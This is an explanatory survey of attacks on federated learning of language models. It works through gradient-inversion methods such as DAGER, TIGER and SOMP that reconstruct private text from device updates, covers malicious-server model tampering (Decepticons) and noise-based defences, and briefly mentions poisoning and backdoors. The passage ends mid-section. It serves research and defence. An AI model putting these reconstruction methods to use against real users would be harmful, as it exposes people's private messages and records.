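# Privacy and security in federated learning of language models: attacks and defences

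## How devices train a language model together, and who could attack

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many participants, with a central server coordinating the work. In its original form, each participant, such as a phone or a hospital, uses its own records to work out how the model should change, then sends the server that change instead of the records. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name and the standard algorithm. One of its two main examples was the phone keyboard. Public text is a poor substitute for what people type on their phones, because they write text messages quite differently from Wikipedia articles, but typed text is sensitive because it includes passwords.

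Google went on to train models for its Gboard keyboard this way. Apple did the same for its QuickType keyboard and Siri, and groups of hospitals and banks have trained shared models on medical and financial records. The term "federated learning" now also covers other arrangements. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which phones upload encrypted text to sealed server hardware instead of computing the model changes themselves. But the first attacks targeted the original arrangement, and the newer defences are hard to understand without it.

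### From a sentence to a gradient

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. The embeddings form the rows of a matrix, one per token. The word-prediction model that McMahan and colleagues tested had a vocabulary of 10,000 words, embeddings of 192 numbers, and 4,950,544 adjustable numbers, or parameters, in total. In the transformer models behind current chatbots, the embeddings and the vectors that later layers compute usually have the same length, called the hidden dimension d.

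To predict the next token, the model condenses the text so far into one vector, h. A second matrix, the output embedding, also has a row for every token. Call the row for token v u(v). The model multiplies h with each row to get a score for each candidate, then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(h · u(v)) / Σⱼ exp(h · u(j))

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The next-token loss is −log P for the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of 1/2, and 4.6 if it gave it 1/100.

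The gradient lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter alone increased slightly. A training step multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate η, and subtracts the result from the parameters, which normally lowers the loss on the text used to compute the gradient. Applying a gradient doesn't require the text itself, which is the appeal of federated learning. But because the gradient is computed from the text, anyone who has both the gradient and the model's parameters can repeat the calculation on guessed sentences and look for a match. Researchers call this kind of reconstruction gradient inversion.

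### One round of federated averaging

Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, set out a template for a training round. The server picks a cohort from the devices that have checked in. Phones might check in only while they are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi, so that their owners notice nothing. Each chosen device downloads the current parameters, w(t), along with a training program. It trains on its own text, ends up with slightly different parameters, and sends back the difference, which is its update: Δₖ for device k. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the model:

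w(t+1) = w(t) + Σₖ (nₖ/n) Δₖ

Here nₖ is the number of training examples on device k and n is the total across the cohort. The server then sends w(t+1) to the next cohort.

Suppose a parameter is 0.50 and the cohort is two phones. Training on the first phone's 300 examples raises the parameter by 0.04, and training on the second phone's 100 examples lowers it by 0.04. Weighting each change by the phone's share of the examples gives a new value of 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.04 − 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.52. McMahan and colleagues wrote the rule as a weighted average of the devices' complete models, which gives the same result because the weights add up to one.

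If every device takes a single step on all its text, then Δₖ is −η times its gradient, so anyone who knows η can recover the gradient. The 2016 paper's advance was to let each device take many steps between uploads. To test this on language, McMahan and colleagues grouped 10 million public posts from a large social network by author, which gave over 500,000 simulated participants, and trained on 200 of them per round. The model needed 820 rounds to guess the next word correctly 10.5% of the time with one step per round, but only 35 with a full pass over each participant's text in batches of eight. Taking many steps also makes Δₖ harder for an attacker to interpret, because it then adds up gradients computed at slightly different parameters.

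That experiment was a simulation on public data. Avent and colleagues say that real deployments on phones typically run for 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days, with 50 to 5,000 devices per round. Google's white paper *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) reports hundreds to thousands of phones per round for the company's keyboard.

### Phones and institutions

Researchers call training "cross-device" when it runs across very many phones and "cross-silo" when it runs across a few organisations. The two differ enough that you may learn little about one from a result in the other.

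| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Up to 10 billion devices | Typically 2 to 100 organisations |
| Availability | A fraction at any time, varying with the hour | Almost always |
| Dropouts | 5% or more of a cohort in each round | Relatively few |
| Model size | Millions of parameters | Billions of parameters |

The first three rows follow Avent and colleagues, though *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) allows for hundreds of organisations in the cross-silo case. For large language models, the most important row is model size. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) puts the practical limit for training on phones at 10 to 20 million parameters, because of the phones' memory, processors and network connections. Institutions can train much larger models. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) cites a project that fine-tuned a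 model with 7 billion parameters across four US Department of Energy supercomputers, using more than 1,700 graphics processors.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, narrows the gap somewhat. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds a correction BA, so the model computes with W₀ + BA. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is small. Training changes only A and B. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with r = 8, that means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model.

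In federated training with LoRA, participants exchange only the small matrices. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file that holds the trained parameters from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. But training still needed 350 gigabytes of graphics memory, because the frozen model has to be in memory to compute the gradients. LoRA therefore reduces the size of the upload much more than the memory a phone needs, and Daly, Eichner and colleagues judged that models with billions of parameters would remain too large to train on phones even with LoRA.

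Judging by the model sizes and participant numbers, most research on large models therefore assumes something close to the cross-silo setting, though it does not always use the term. *FederatedScope-LLM* (2023), a software package for federated fine-tuning, lists the cross-device case among the problems still to solve. *OpenFedLLM* (2024) treats organisations with their own data centres as the straightforward case and phones as the hard one. *DP-FedLoRA* (2025) refers to fine-tuning "on-device" large models in its title, but its experiment simulates 20 participants, two of them active in each round, on one data-centre graphics processor. This is a reasonable way to compare algorithms, but it does not show how they would perform on millions of phones that drop in and out.

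### The words inside an update

McMahan and colleagues pointed out in a footnote that, for a simple model that only registers which words occur, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words someone typed. Larger language models have the same weakness in their input embedding.

For example, a language model might have a vocabulary of five words (the, cat, sat, dog, ran) and separate matrices for its input and output embeddings. If a phone's owner types "the cat sat", the model trains on two predictions: "cat" after "the", and "sat" after "the cat". To make them, it looks up the input rows for "the" and "cat". It doesn't look up the input rows for "dog" or "ran", so changing those rows would not change the loss, and their gradient is exactly zero.

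The output embedding behaves differently. Every prediction involves a score for every word in the vocabulary, so every row gets a gradient: P(v) times h, or (P(v) − 1) times h if v was the word that actually came next. Write g₁ and g₂ for the gradients that reach the two input positions, and h₁ and h₂ for the vectors behind the two predictions. If the model starts out giving each word a probability of 0.2, the update contains these rows:

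| Word | Input-embedding gradient | Output-embedding gradient |
|---|---|---|
| the | g₁ | 0.2h₁ + 0.2h₂ |
| cat | g₂ | −0.8h₁ + 0.2h₂ |
| sat | 0 | 0.2h₁ − 0.8h₂ |
| dog | 0 | 0.2h₁ + 0.2h₂ |
| ran | 0 | 0.2h₁ + 0.2h₂ |

The middle column lists what the owner typed, except for the last word, "sat", which the model only had to predict and never used as input. The −0.8 in the right-hand column exposes it anyway. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for the input side: a token's row in the gradient is the sum of the gradients at all positions where that token was an input, so the row is zero if there are no such positions. This holds for any length of text and any size of model.

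Many models use a single matrix for both jobs. Each word then has one row, and its gradient is the sum of the two columns above. "Dog" now has a gradient of 0.2h₁ + 0.2h₂ although nobody typed it, so an attacker can no longer just look for zeros. GPT-2, Gemma and the smallest Llama 3.2 model share the matrix, and Shrikanth and colleagues note that sharing is standard in the small models most likely to run on phones. Pythia, a family of open research models, uses separate matrices.

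The blur is a nuisance for the attacker more than a protection. Shrikanth and colleagues tried to extract the word list from the combined update of four participants with 32 film-review sentences each. On the smallest Pythia model they tested, they found 866 of the 921 distinct tokens, with no false entries. On GPT-2 they found 875 of 906, but only by accepting the 4,096 rows with the largest gradients as candidates, so that about four in five entries on the list were wrong. (An earlier paper is hard to square with this. Gupta, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models*, describe reading the word list straight from the non-zero rows of GPT-2, where by the argument above nearly every row should be non-zero.)

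*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) classed the leak of a word list as "shallow", because the list doesn't give the order of the words and the original sentence is hard to infer from it. But a surname and the name of a drug may be all an attacker wants, and a short list of candidate words makes it far easier to search for whole sentences.

One remedy is to leave the embeddings out of training. Gupta and colleagues started from a public pre-trained model and froze its word embeddings, which stopped their own attack with minimal loss of quality. Freezing them reduced quality more when they trained a model from scratch. LoRA as Hu and colleagues first tested it has a similar effect, since they trained only matrices in the model's attention layers. But gradients from other parts of a model can also reveal the words. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*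 (2026) presents a way to get a word list from the gradients of small added modules, by checking which words in the vocabulary have vectors consistent with the gradient.

### Who could attack

How much an attacker can exploit depends on which part of the system they can access. Avent and colleagues classify attackers by their point of access and by whether they only observe or also tamper.

An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but tries to learn private data from the messages it receives. In practice, the attacker could be an intruder or an employee who can store and study these messages but cannot deploy new code. Such an attacker sees every device's update in every round and knows the model each device started from, which is the information gradient inversion requires. Organisations try to prevent such attacks with rules as well as cryptography. According to Google's white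 paper, its federated learning service neither logs individual updates nor gives anyone access to them, and enforces this with access controls and code reviews. These measures make spying harder for an employee, but outsiders have to trust that Google follows them.

A malicious server sees the same messages as an honest one but also departs from the protocol. It can send out an altered model whose gradients expose more text than the original model's would. It can also add fabricated messages to the aggregation to isolate one real person's contribution. In 2024, Daly, Eichner and colleagues listed robust defences against this second attack that work at scale among the open problems.

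The owner of a participating device has a narrower view, seeing only the models that the server sends out and the device's own update. But two successive models differ by the cohort's combined update, so a participant who holds both can work backwards to a mixture of everyone's gradients. An organisation in a cross-silo federation routinely receives both. A phone often won't, since each phone will probably take part only once in a given training task, according to Avent and colleagues. But outsiders can join most easily through a phone, and a malicious participant can send back any update it likes.

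The last type of attacker has only the finished model. Many people could be in this position, since a keyboard model may be on hundreds of millions of phones. Most of them can only type and watch the suggestions, but someone with full control of their phone can copy the parameters. Neither sees any updates, so they can extract only what the model has memorised. Engineers at the company have more access than these users but less than an attacker who sees the updates. On Gboard, some of them may open the model after every round.

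All four attackers can try to steal data. Corrupting the model requires the power to interfere with training, which an honest-but-curious attacker lacks by definition. This is usually done by a malicious participant who trains on false text or sends a false update, an attack called poisoning. Poisoning may damage the model generally or plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Defences against theft and corruption can conflict, because a server that cannot see individual updates cannot pick out one that looks wrong.

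### What differential privacy promises

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic technique that lets the server learn the sum of many devices' updates without seeing any individual update. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a server that keeps its contents secret even from the server's operator and can prove to outsiders which program it is running.

Neither limits what the sum or the finished model gives away. Differential privacy does, with random noise and a mathematical guarantee. Let A be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them also contains a particular person's data. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

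P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The person can be in either dataset, so the bound works in both directions. For example, S could be the event that the trained model completes a particular sentence with Anna's address. If that has a 1% chance of happening when Anna's data are absent, then with ε = 1 and a negligible δ it has at most a 2.7% chance when they are present. An attacker who sees it happen learns rather little about whether Anna took part. The factor e^ε grows fast, reaching about 22,000 at ε = 10, where the formula alone rules out almost nothing. δ is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed this factor. Daly and colleagues report in their 2024 paper that Google set δ at one in ten billion for its keyboard models.

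The strength of the guarantee depends on how D and D′ differ. Under example-level privacy, they differ by one training example, such as a single message. Under user-level privacy, they differ by everything one person contributed, which makes the guarantee much stronger. Suppose Anna typed her address in 200 messages. With ε = 0.1 per message (and δ = 0), removing one message changes the probability of any result by at most about 10%. Removing all 200 raises the bound to ε = 20, which allows the probability to change by a factor of nearly 500 million. The model could therefore memorise her address without violating the example-level guarantee. The Gboard white paper justifies its choice of user-level privacy on the grounds that each person contributes many examples.

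The standard definition of differential privacy in federated learning protects all of one client's records, and in a cross-silo federation of hospitals, each client is a whole hospital. With five hospitals, this guarantee is very hard to deliver, because noise strong enough to hide one hospital's contribution also obscures much of what the other four contributed. Protecting each patient is a different guarantee, so a paper that reports an ε has to specify whether it applies to hospitals or patients.

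The guarantee also applies only against people who see just the output of A. If the server adds the noise after averaging, the inequality limits what anyone who later gets the model can learn about users' data, but the server has already handled that data without noise. Avent and colleagues warn that such a system can protect users strongly against the analysts who receive the model, yet offer no guarantee against a malicious server.

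## Reading text from one device's update: DAGER and TIGER

In the simplest attack on federated learning, an honest-but-curious server studies the update from one device. Early attacks of this kind recovered short sentences with the words jumbled. In 2024, DAGER recovered 128 film reviews at a time almost word for word. TIGER, from June 2026, can still recover text from a gradient with a little added noise.

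### Guessing a text until its gradient matches

The early attackers worked by trial and error. They filled a dummy text with random embeddings, x\*, ran the model on it and computed the gradient. Then they measured how far this gradient was from the one the device had sent, adjusted x\* to narrow the gap, and repeated the process thousands of times. In symbols, they searched for the x\* that minimises

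‖∇L(x\*) − ∇L(x)‖²

where x is the private text and ∇L(x) is the gradient in the update. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* introduced the method, usually called DLG, and applied it to images and to BERT, an older language model from Google.

The method suits images because a pixel can become slightly brighter or darker, while words have no such in-between values. The search usually ends at a list of numbers that isn't the embedding of any word, and the nearest word may be the wrong one. Word order is even harder to recover. A model's input combines information about each token's identity and position, and the identity information dominates. Feng, Chegne and colleagues (2025) give this as the reason, in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, that attacks that only match gradients can find many of the right words but struggle to put them in order.

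Later attacks tried to compensate. TAG (2021) added a second measure of the difference between the gradients. LAMP (2022) alternated between adjusting the embeddings and reordering the words, using a separate language model to score how plausible each arrangement was as text. FILM (Gupta et al., 2022) took the word list from the embedding gradient and used what the model had memorised to put the words in order.

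These papers mostly score reconstructions with ROUGE. ROUGE-1 measures how many individual words the original and the reconstruction share, and ROUGE-2 measures how many pairs of neighbouring words they share. A perfect score is 100, or 1 in some papers. *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) tested the older attacks on GPT-2. With a single short sentence, TAG scored 7 on ROUGE-1 and LAMP scored 73. With eight sentences in the batch, LAMP's score fell to 9. Even LAMP's better results could be hard to read. For example, it reconstructed "Sarah devoured the cakes in the kitchen last night" as "Sarah imaginary even kitchen dev devoured cakes last night".

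### Testing every word in the vocabulary

DAGER turns the discreteness of words to the attacker's advantage. GPT-2 has only about 50,000 tokens, so an attacker can try them all, using the gradient of the model's attention weights to test each one with little compute.

Attention is the part of a transformer layer that lets each token's vector draw on the vectors of other tokens. Suppose the device's batch contains b tokens in total. Stack their embeddings into a matrix Z with b rows and d columns. The first attention layer multiplies Z by a weight matrix W to get another matrix, Q = ZW, whose rows are called queries. By the chain rule, the gradient for W is

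∂L/∂W = Zᵀ · ∂L/∂Q

The device sends the left-hand side to the server. Write zₜ for the embedding of token t. Column j of the gradient is then

Σₜ (∂L/∂Q)ₜⱼ zₜ

which is a weighted sum of the embeddings in the batch. The attacker doesn't know the weights and doesn't need them. Whatever they are, the columns can't leave the space that the embeddings span. If b is smaller than d, and ∂L/∂Q has rank b (meaning that none of its rows is a combination of the others), the columns span exactly the same space as the embeddings. The same argument applies to the layer's other two input matrices, which produce its "keys" and "values".

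A small example has d = 3 and a text of two tokens, "cat" with embedding (1, 0, 1) and "sat" with embedding (0, 1, 1). If the rows of ∂L/∂Q are (2, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 2), the three columns of the gradient are:

- 2 × cat + 1 × sat = (2, 1, 3)
- 1 × cat − 1 × sat = (1, −1, 0)
- 1 × cat + 2 × sat = (1, 2, 3)

The server receives only the numbers on the right. In each column the third number is the sum of the first two, so all three columns lie in the plane x₃ = x₁ + x₂. The attacker can now measure how far every word in the vocabulary is from that plane:

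| Word | Embedding | Distance from the plane |
|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 1, 0) | 1.15 |
| cat | (1, 0, 1) | 0 |
| sat | (0, 1, 1) | 0 |
| dog | (1, 0, 0) | 0.58 |
| ran | (0, 1, −2) | 1.73 |

Another word could lie in the plane by coincidence, such as one with the embedding (1, 1, 2). But a plane has no volume, so a randomly placed point in three-dimensional space has zero probability of landing in it. The same is true of a 391-dimensional subspace of GPT-2's 768-dimensional embedding space. b has to be smaller than d because, in this example, three tokens with embeddings in independent directions would span the whole space, and every word would pass.

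Computers round numbers, so even the right embeddings land slightly off the subspace. Petrov and colleagues therefore accept a token if its embedding is less than 0.00001 from the subspace. On GPT-2, which adds position information to the embeddings before the first layer, they test every token at every position. Llama models bring in position information later, so the test gives one unordered list of tokens for the whole batch.

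The test doesn't use the gradient of the embedding matrix, so freezing the embeddings, which stopped the attack by Gupta and colleagues, doesn't stop this one.

### Putting the words in order

DAGER finds the order by repeating the test on the second layer. GPT-2, Llama and Gemma are decoders, so each token's vector depends on the tokens before it but not on those after it. After the first layer, "sat" has a different vector when it follows "cat" than when it follows "dog". These vectors are the input to the second attention layer, whose gradient follows the same formula.

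The attacker has the model, so they can compute the vector for any short sequence and check whether it lies in the span of the second layer's gradient. They test each word that might come first, extend those that pass with each possible next word, and repeat until no longer sequence passes. In the example, "cat" passes as the first word, and then "cat sat" passes. "Sat" fails as the first word because the device never computed a vector for "sat" in that position.

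Petrov and colleagues illustrate the two stages on GPT-2 with a batch of 32 texts containing 391 tokens in total. The first-layer test cut about 50,000 possible opening tokens to fewer than 300, and adding the second-layer test left exactly the 32 real ones. Every test needs only a forward pass through the first layer, so the attack is practical on large models too.

BERT is harder to attack this way because it is an encoder, in which every token's vector depends on the whole sentence. The attacker can't test a partial sentence and has to try complete ones, whose number grows exponentially with length. DAGER tries at most 10 million combinations. On film reviews it recovered single texts from BERT perfectly, but its ROUGE-1 score dropped to 37 for batches of eight.

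### How much DAGER recovers

Most of the experiments used models with a small classifier on top, for example to label a film review as positive or negative. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, averaged over 100 batches, for reviews of about 10 to 27 words from the Rotten Tomatoes dataset.

| Model | Hidden dimension d | 16 reviews | 32 reviews | 64 reviews | 128 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
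| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 44.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

The scores collapse when the number of tokens gets too close to d, but a bigger model allows more tokens before this happens, so the size of modern models does not hide the text. The paper's main claim, ROUGE scores above 0.99 for batches of up to 128, fairly summarises the results on Llama 2, though the score with that model was 0.982 on another set of short reviews.

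Length alone does not prevent reconstruction, since DAGER also recovered on GPT-2 a perfect copy of a 512-token excerpt from a European Court of Human Rights case, where LAMP scored 10. The main constraint is time. Llama 2 runs with 128 reviews took about five hours per batch on one data-centre graphics processor, which is practical for an attacker who has chosen a target.

LoRA makes the attack harder. Its small matrix A maps each embedding to r numbers, where r is the LoRA rank. The gradient of A contains only r weighted sums of the embeddings, and r sums can't span the space of more than r tokens. The limit on the number of tokens in a batch is therefore r instead of the hidden dimension.

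Petrov and colleagues report success with LoRA at one rank, r = 256. They attacked Llama 3.1 8B with four reviews per batch and got a ROUGE-1 score of 94.8. They first trained the model for three epochs (passes over the data), because B starts at zero and the gradient of A is zero until B changes. Their attack requires the batch to have fewer than r tokens. Four short reviews easily meet this condition at r = 256, but r = 8, the rank in the LoRA example above, would allow only seven tokens. So DAGER does work under LoRA, but the evidence comes from a much higher rank than many people use.

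### TIGER replaces the test with a distance

Noise, a small random number added to every entry of the gradient, causes a different problem because the columns no longer lie exactly in the subspace. The attacker can still estimate the subspace, but the estimate is slightly tilted. In the example with "cat" and "sat", the distance for "cat" might rise from 0 to 0.02. DAGER would then reject "cat" because its threshold is 0.00001, even though "cat" is still much closer to the plane than "dog" at 0.58.

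Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, use the distance itself. Their attack recovers a decoder's text one token at a time. It starts from a random vector for the next token, runs it through the model's first 15 layers together with the tokens already found, and adds up the squared distances from the subspaces at those layers:

ℓ = Σₗ D(zₗ / ‖zₗ‖, Pₗ)²

Here zₗ is the vector that enters layer l, Pₗ is the projection onto the subspace estimated from that layer's gradient, and D is the distance between a vector and its projection. Dividing by the length ‖zₗ‖ prevents the search from reducing ℓ by shrinking the vector to zero. Gradient descent adjusts the starting vector to reduce ℓ. The attack runs 3,000 steps from each of 500 random starting points, keeps the best result, and picks the vocabulary word whose embedding is closest to it in direction.

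One layer wouldn't be enough for this, because its subspace contains infinitely many points that aren't words, all at distance zero. Requiring the vector to fit 15 subspaces at once rules out most of these points. It also lets the attack combine weak evidence from many layers when noise has made each one less reliable. With a batch of texts, the search may find the same opening word repeatedly, so TIGER penalises opening words that resemble those it has already found. Without this penalty, the ROUGE-1 score in one test with four texts fell from 55 to 32.

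The main experiments used Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, and passages from Wikipedia cut to 16 tokens. The noise was Gaussian with standard deviation σ, added independently to every entry of the gradient. These are TIGER's ROUGE-1 scores, averaged over ten batches:

| Passages in the batch | σ = 0 | σ = 0.00001 | σ = 0.0001 | σ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 2 | 98.9 | 89.8 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
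| 4 | 99.1 | 92.9 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

Kalikman and colleagues' table shows that TIGER scores above 70% at noise levels up to σ = 0.001 only for a single passage of 16 tokens, though their introduction states the result more generally. With eight passages the score is 19%, and some of that overlap with the original text could come from common words such as "the". Mixing several passages lowers the score much more than lengthening a single passage does. At σ = 0.00005, TIGER scores 91% on one passage of 128 tokens but only 40% on eight passages of 16 tokens, although the total length is the same.

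Kalikman and colleagues report that DAGER scored exactly zero at every noise level they tried, but they kept its strict first-layer threshold, which was not designed for noise. Petrov and colleagues had already tested a version adapted to noise, which averages distances over several layers. On GPT-2 with one review, that version scored 74 at σ = 0.00001 and 21 at σ = 0.0001. TIGER still seems much more robust to noise, but the two papers used different models and texts, so their scores are not directly comparable.

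The two groups also disagree about rounding. Kalikman and colleagues stored the gradients in BF16, a 16-bit number format, and found that DAGER's score dropped to zero while TIGER's fell only from 99 to 95. Petrov and colleagues had reported scores above 99 for DAGER on Llama models "at 16-bit quantization". They may have used a different 16-bit format or rounded something other than the gradients.

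### What the noise would mean as a privacy guarantee

Kalikman and colleagues describe the noisy tests as defended by differential privacy, but they state no privacy budget and apply no clipping. Without a limit on the length of an update, no amount of noise yields a finite ε, because a person with an unusual text could change the gradient by more than the noise would hide.

If the device had first clipped its update to a maximum length of 1, then with σ = 0.001 the limit would be 1,000 times the noise on each entry. The average privacy loss under Gaussian noise is half the square of that ratio, so ε for a single round would be around 500,000, which is too large to be a meaningful privacy guarantee. For the limit to equal σ, the device would have to clip its entire update to a length of 0.001.

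TIGER's results therefore provide little evidence about whether proper differential privacy stops gradient inversion. They do show that a little noise can't be relied on to protect the data, at least when a device trains on one short text. The same paper suggests that a defender could have added much more noise without harming the model. When Kalikman and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on question answering with noisy gradients, its accuracy barely changed until σ exceeded 0.01, ten times the strongest noise they attacked.

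### Bigger batches, longer texts and LoRA

Two other attacks from 2026 use the same subspaces to handle more text or LoRA. *SOMP* (Li and Li, March 2026) focuses on batches of long documents. *FEDSPY-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, April 2026) is designed for more types of model and fine-tuning.

SOMP first uses the subspaces to shortlist words. It then builds candidate sentences from them, favouring those that fit the second layer's gradient and read like natural language. Finally, it computes the gradient that each candidate would have produced and looks for a small set whose gradients add up to the observed one. It picks the candidate that matches best, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this with the remainder until it has as many texts as the batch contains. Li and Li found that removing this last stage lowered the scores more than removing any other part.

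SOMP scored 88 on ROUGE-1 and DAGER scored 69 in tests on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using batches of eight IMDB film reviews cut off at 512 tokens. The gap appears to widen with 16 reviews per batch, where Li and Li report 76 for SOMP and 32 for DAGER. They label these scores ROUGE-L, which also takes word order into account, but they label the matching scores for smaller batches ROUGE-2 in their appendix. They also plot results for batches of up to 128 reviews.

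Their results on GPT-2 are puzzling. With eight IMDB reviews, Li and Li report ROUGE-1 scores of 87 for SOMP and 68 for DAGER. Eight such reviews would normally contain far more than 768 tokens, around which Petrov and colleagues saw DAGER collapse. The sample texts in the SOMP paper look like beginnings and endings of reviews spliced together, for instance "This sequel is quite lack of choreography." If the model trained on these texts, its inputs were much shorter than 512 tokens. Until someone clears this up, I would be cautious about treating SOMP as proof that long documents in large batches are exposed.

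FedSpy-LLM matches gradients, as DLG did, but penalises guesses that stray from the subspace. It recovers some text, though often not much, at batch sizes where DAGER recovers nothing. With 128 film reviews on GPT-2, its ROUGE-1 score was 28. DAGER was clearly better on smaller batches of short sentences, scoring 86 to FedSpy-LLM's 48 with 64 sentences. FedSpy-LLM did better on BERT, where DAGER's search takes so much computation, scoring 67 to DAGER's 41 with 16 short sentences. Meerza and colleagues also attacked clinical notes, the most sensitive text in any of these tests. On GPT-2, FedSpy-LLM scored 77 and DAGER scored 71 with 16 notes in a batch, but with 64 notes they scored 18 and 2.

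Li and Li didn't test LoRA. Meerza and colleagues tested SLoRA, a variant of LoRA for federated learning, and FedAdapter, which trains small layers inserted into the model. With four short sentences on Llama 2 7B, FedSpy-LLM's ROUGE-1 score fell from 97 under full training to 56 under SLoRA and 41 under FedAdapter. DAGER's fell from 100 to 49 and 38. Training fewer parameters therefore protected a good part of the text, but not all of it, and FedSpy-LLM's lead over DAGER under these two methods was fairly small.

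### How realistic are the tests?

In all of these attacks, the attacker needs to see an individual device's update. Li and Li's "aggregated" gradients are averaged over the texts in one device's batch, not over many devices. Meerza and colleagues explicitly exclude secure aggregation, and Petrov and colleagues recommend it as a defence, along with larger batches and noise. So the results apply to systems without secure aggregation, or to an intruder who obtains updates before the server combines them.

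Researchers have also tended to switch off features of ordinary training that hinder an attacker. One is dropout, which disables a random part of the model at each training step to keep it from fitting the data too closely. The attacker doesn't know which parts were off, so even the correct text gives the wrong gradient. In work first presented in October 2024, Feng and colleagues found that the code for DLG, TAG and LAMP commonly ran with dropout disabled. LAMP also relied on knowing the exact length of every text.

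Their own attack, GRAB, guesses the dropout pattern and the text together. It then searches for the best word order and treats padding (the filler that brings texts to equal length) as another token to place, so the attacker doesn't need to know the lengths. They tested it on BERT and a related model, with dropout on and the embeddings frozen, and recovered up to 48.5 percentage points more of the text than the best earlier attack. This suggests that dropout makes attacks harder but doesn't prevent them. That may not apply to DAGER or TIGER, whose papers report no tests with dropout. If dropout changes the embeddings before they reach the first attention layer, the subspace will contain the changed vectors, and the ordinary vocabulary embeddings should fail DAGER's test. TIGER also assumes that the attacker knows the number of texts and their lengths. Knowing the number is plausible, because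 a server that weights devices by their number of examples needs it, but knowing the lengths is less plausible.

Another objection is that devices usually take many training steps before they send anything. This turns out to help less than one might expect. As long as the embeddings stay fixed, each step changes the first attention matrix by −η Zᵀ Gₜ, where Gₜ is that step's version of ∂L/∂Q. The total change is

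ΔW = −η Zᵀ (G₁ + G₂ + … )

which is still Zᵀ times some matrix, so the word test works as before. In the second layer the inputs do shift during training, but only slightly if the learning rate is low. Petrov and colleagues let GPT-2 train on 16 reviews in batches of four for ten epochs, which makes 40 steps, and DAGER still scored 95. At a learning rate five times higher it scored 84. Li and Li got similar results for SOMP.

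The amount of text matters more, because Z has to cover everything the device trained on in that round. In these multi-step tests the device held just 16 reviews. A hospital training on 1,000 notes of 300 tokens each would have 300,000 tokens, but the limit for Llama 2 7B is 4,096. A phone would hold far less text, but its model would be small too. With the 192-number embeddings of the word-prediction model that McMahan and colleagues tested, 20 text messages of ten tokens each would be too many. In both cases the gradient would probably span the whole space and DAGER's test would exclude nothing. LoRA, the usual way to fine-tune large models across institutions, lowers the limit further. The attacks are therefore most dangerous when a participant trains all of a large model's weights on a small amount of text and sends the result where the server can read it.

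## A server that alters the model it sends out: Decepticons and MineGrad

DAGER and TIGER attack updates from an ordinary model, and DAGER fails once a device trains on too much text. A malicious server can get past this limit by sending out a model that is useless for predicting words but makes the updates reveal far more of the text. *Decepticons* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) did this with standard transformers and recovered thousands of tokens at a time. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) did it with LoRA, where devices share only a small part of the gradient.

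### An attack that changes only the parameters

Much of the method comes from *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021), an earlier attack by the same group, which added a layer to a model so that its gradient kept different inputs apart. The group tested it mostly on images, but in one test on text they recovered 110 of 128 sentences perfectly. The added layer took in a whole sentence at once, which ordinary transformer layers don't do, so anyone who compared the model with the standard design could have found it.

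Decepticons assumes that the app on the device is honest and has checked that the model is a standard transformer. The server maliciously alters only the parameter values, which devices expect to change in every round. It can send the normal model for weeks, send the altered one to a single group of devices for one round, and then go back to normal. The next model overwrites the altered one, so a later inspection of the device finds nothing.

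The attacker therefore needs to control the model for one round, but doesn't need to change any code. Fowl and colleagues point out that the attacker could be an intruder with brief access to the server, a disgruntled employee or someone who intercepts the traffic. It could also be the new owner of an app that users trusted before it was sold.

### Counting the words

The attack starts with the word list that the embedding gradient gives away. Fowl and colleagues add how often each word occurs.

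Some models have a bias in their output layer, a number for each word that raises or lowers its score. The gradient for word v's bias is the sum of P(v), the probability the model gives v, over all predictions, minus the number of times v actually came next. P(v) is close to zero for most words, so the gradient is roughly minus the number of times v occurred. Word counts recovered this way were more than 99% accurate. GPT-2 has no such bias, so the attackers used the lengths of the rows in the embedding gradient instead. On 13,824 tokens of Wikipedia text, 93.1% of the resulting list was correct.

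This step works on an unaltered model too. But a list of thousands of words, possibly from many people, doesn't show who wrote what.

### Pulling the embeddings apart

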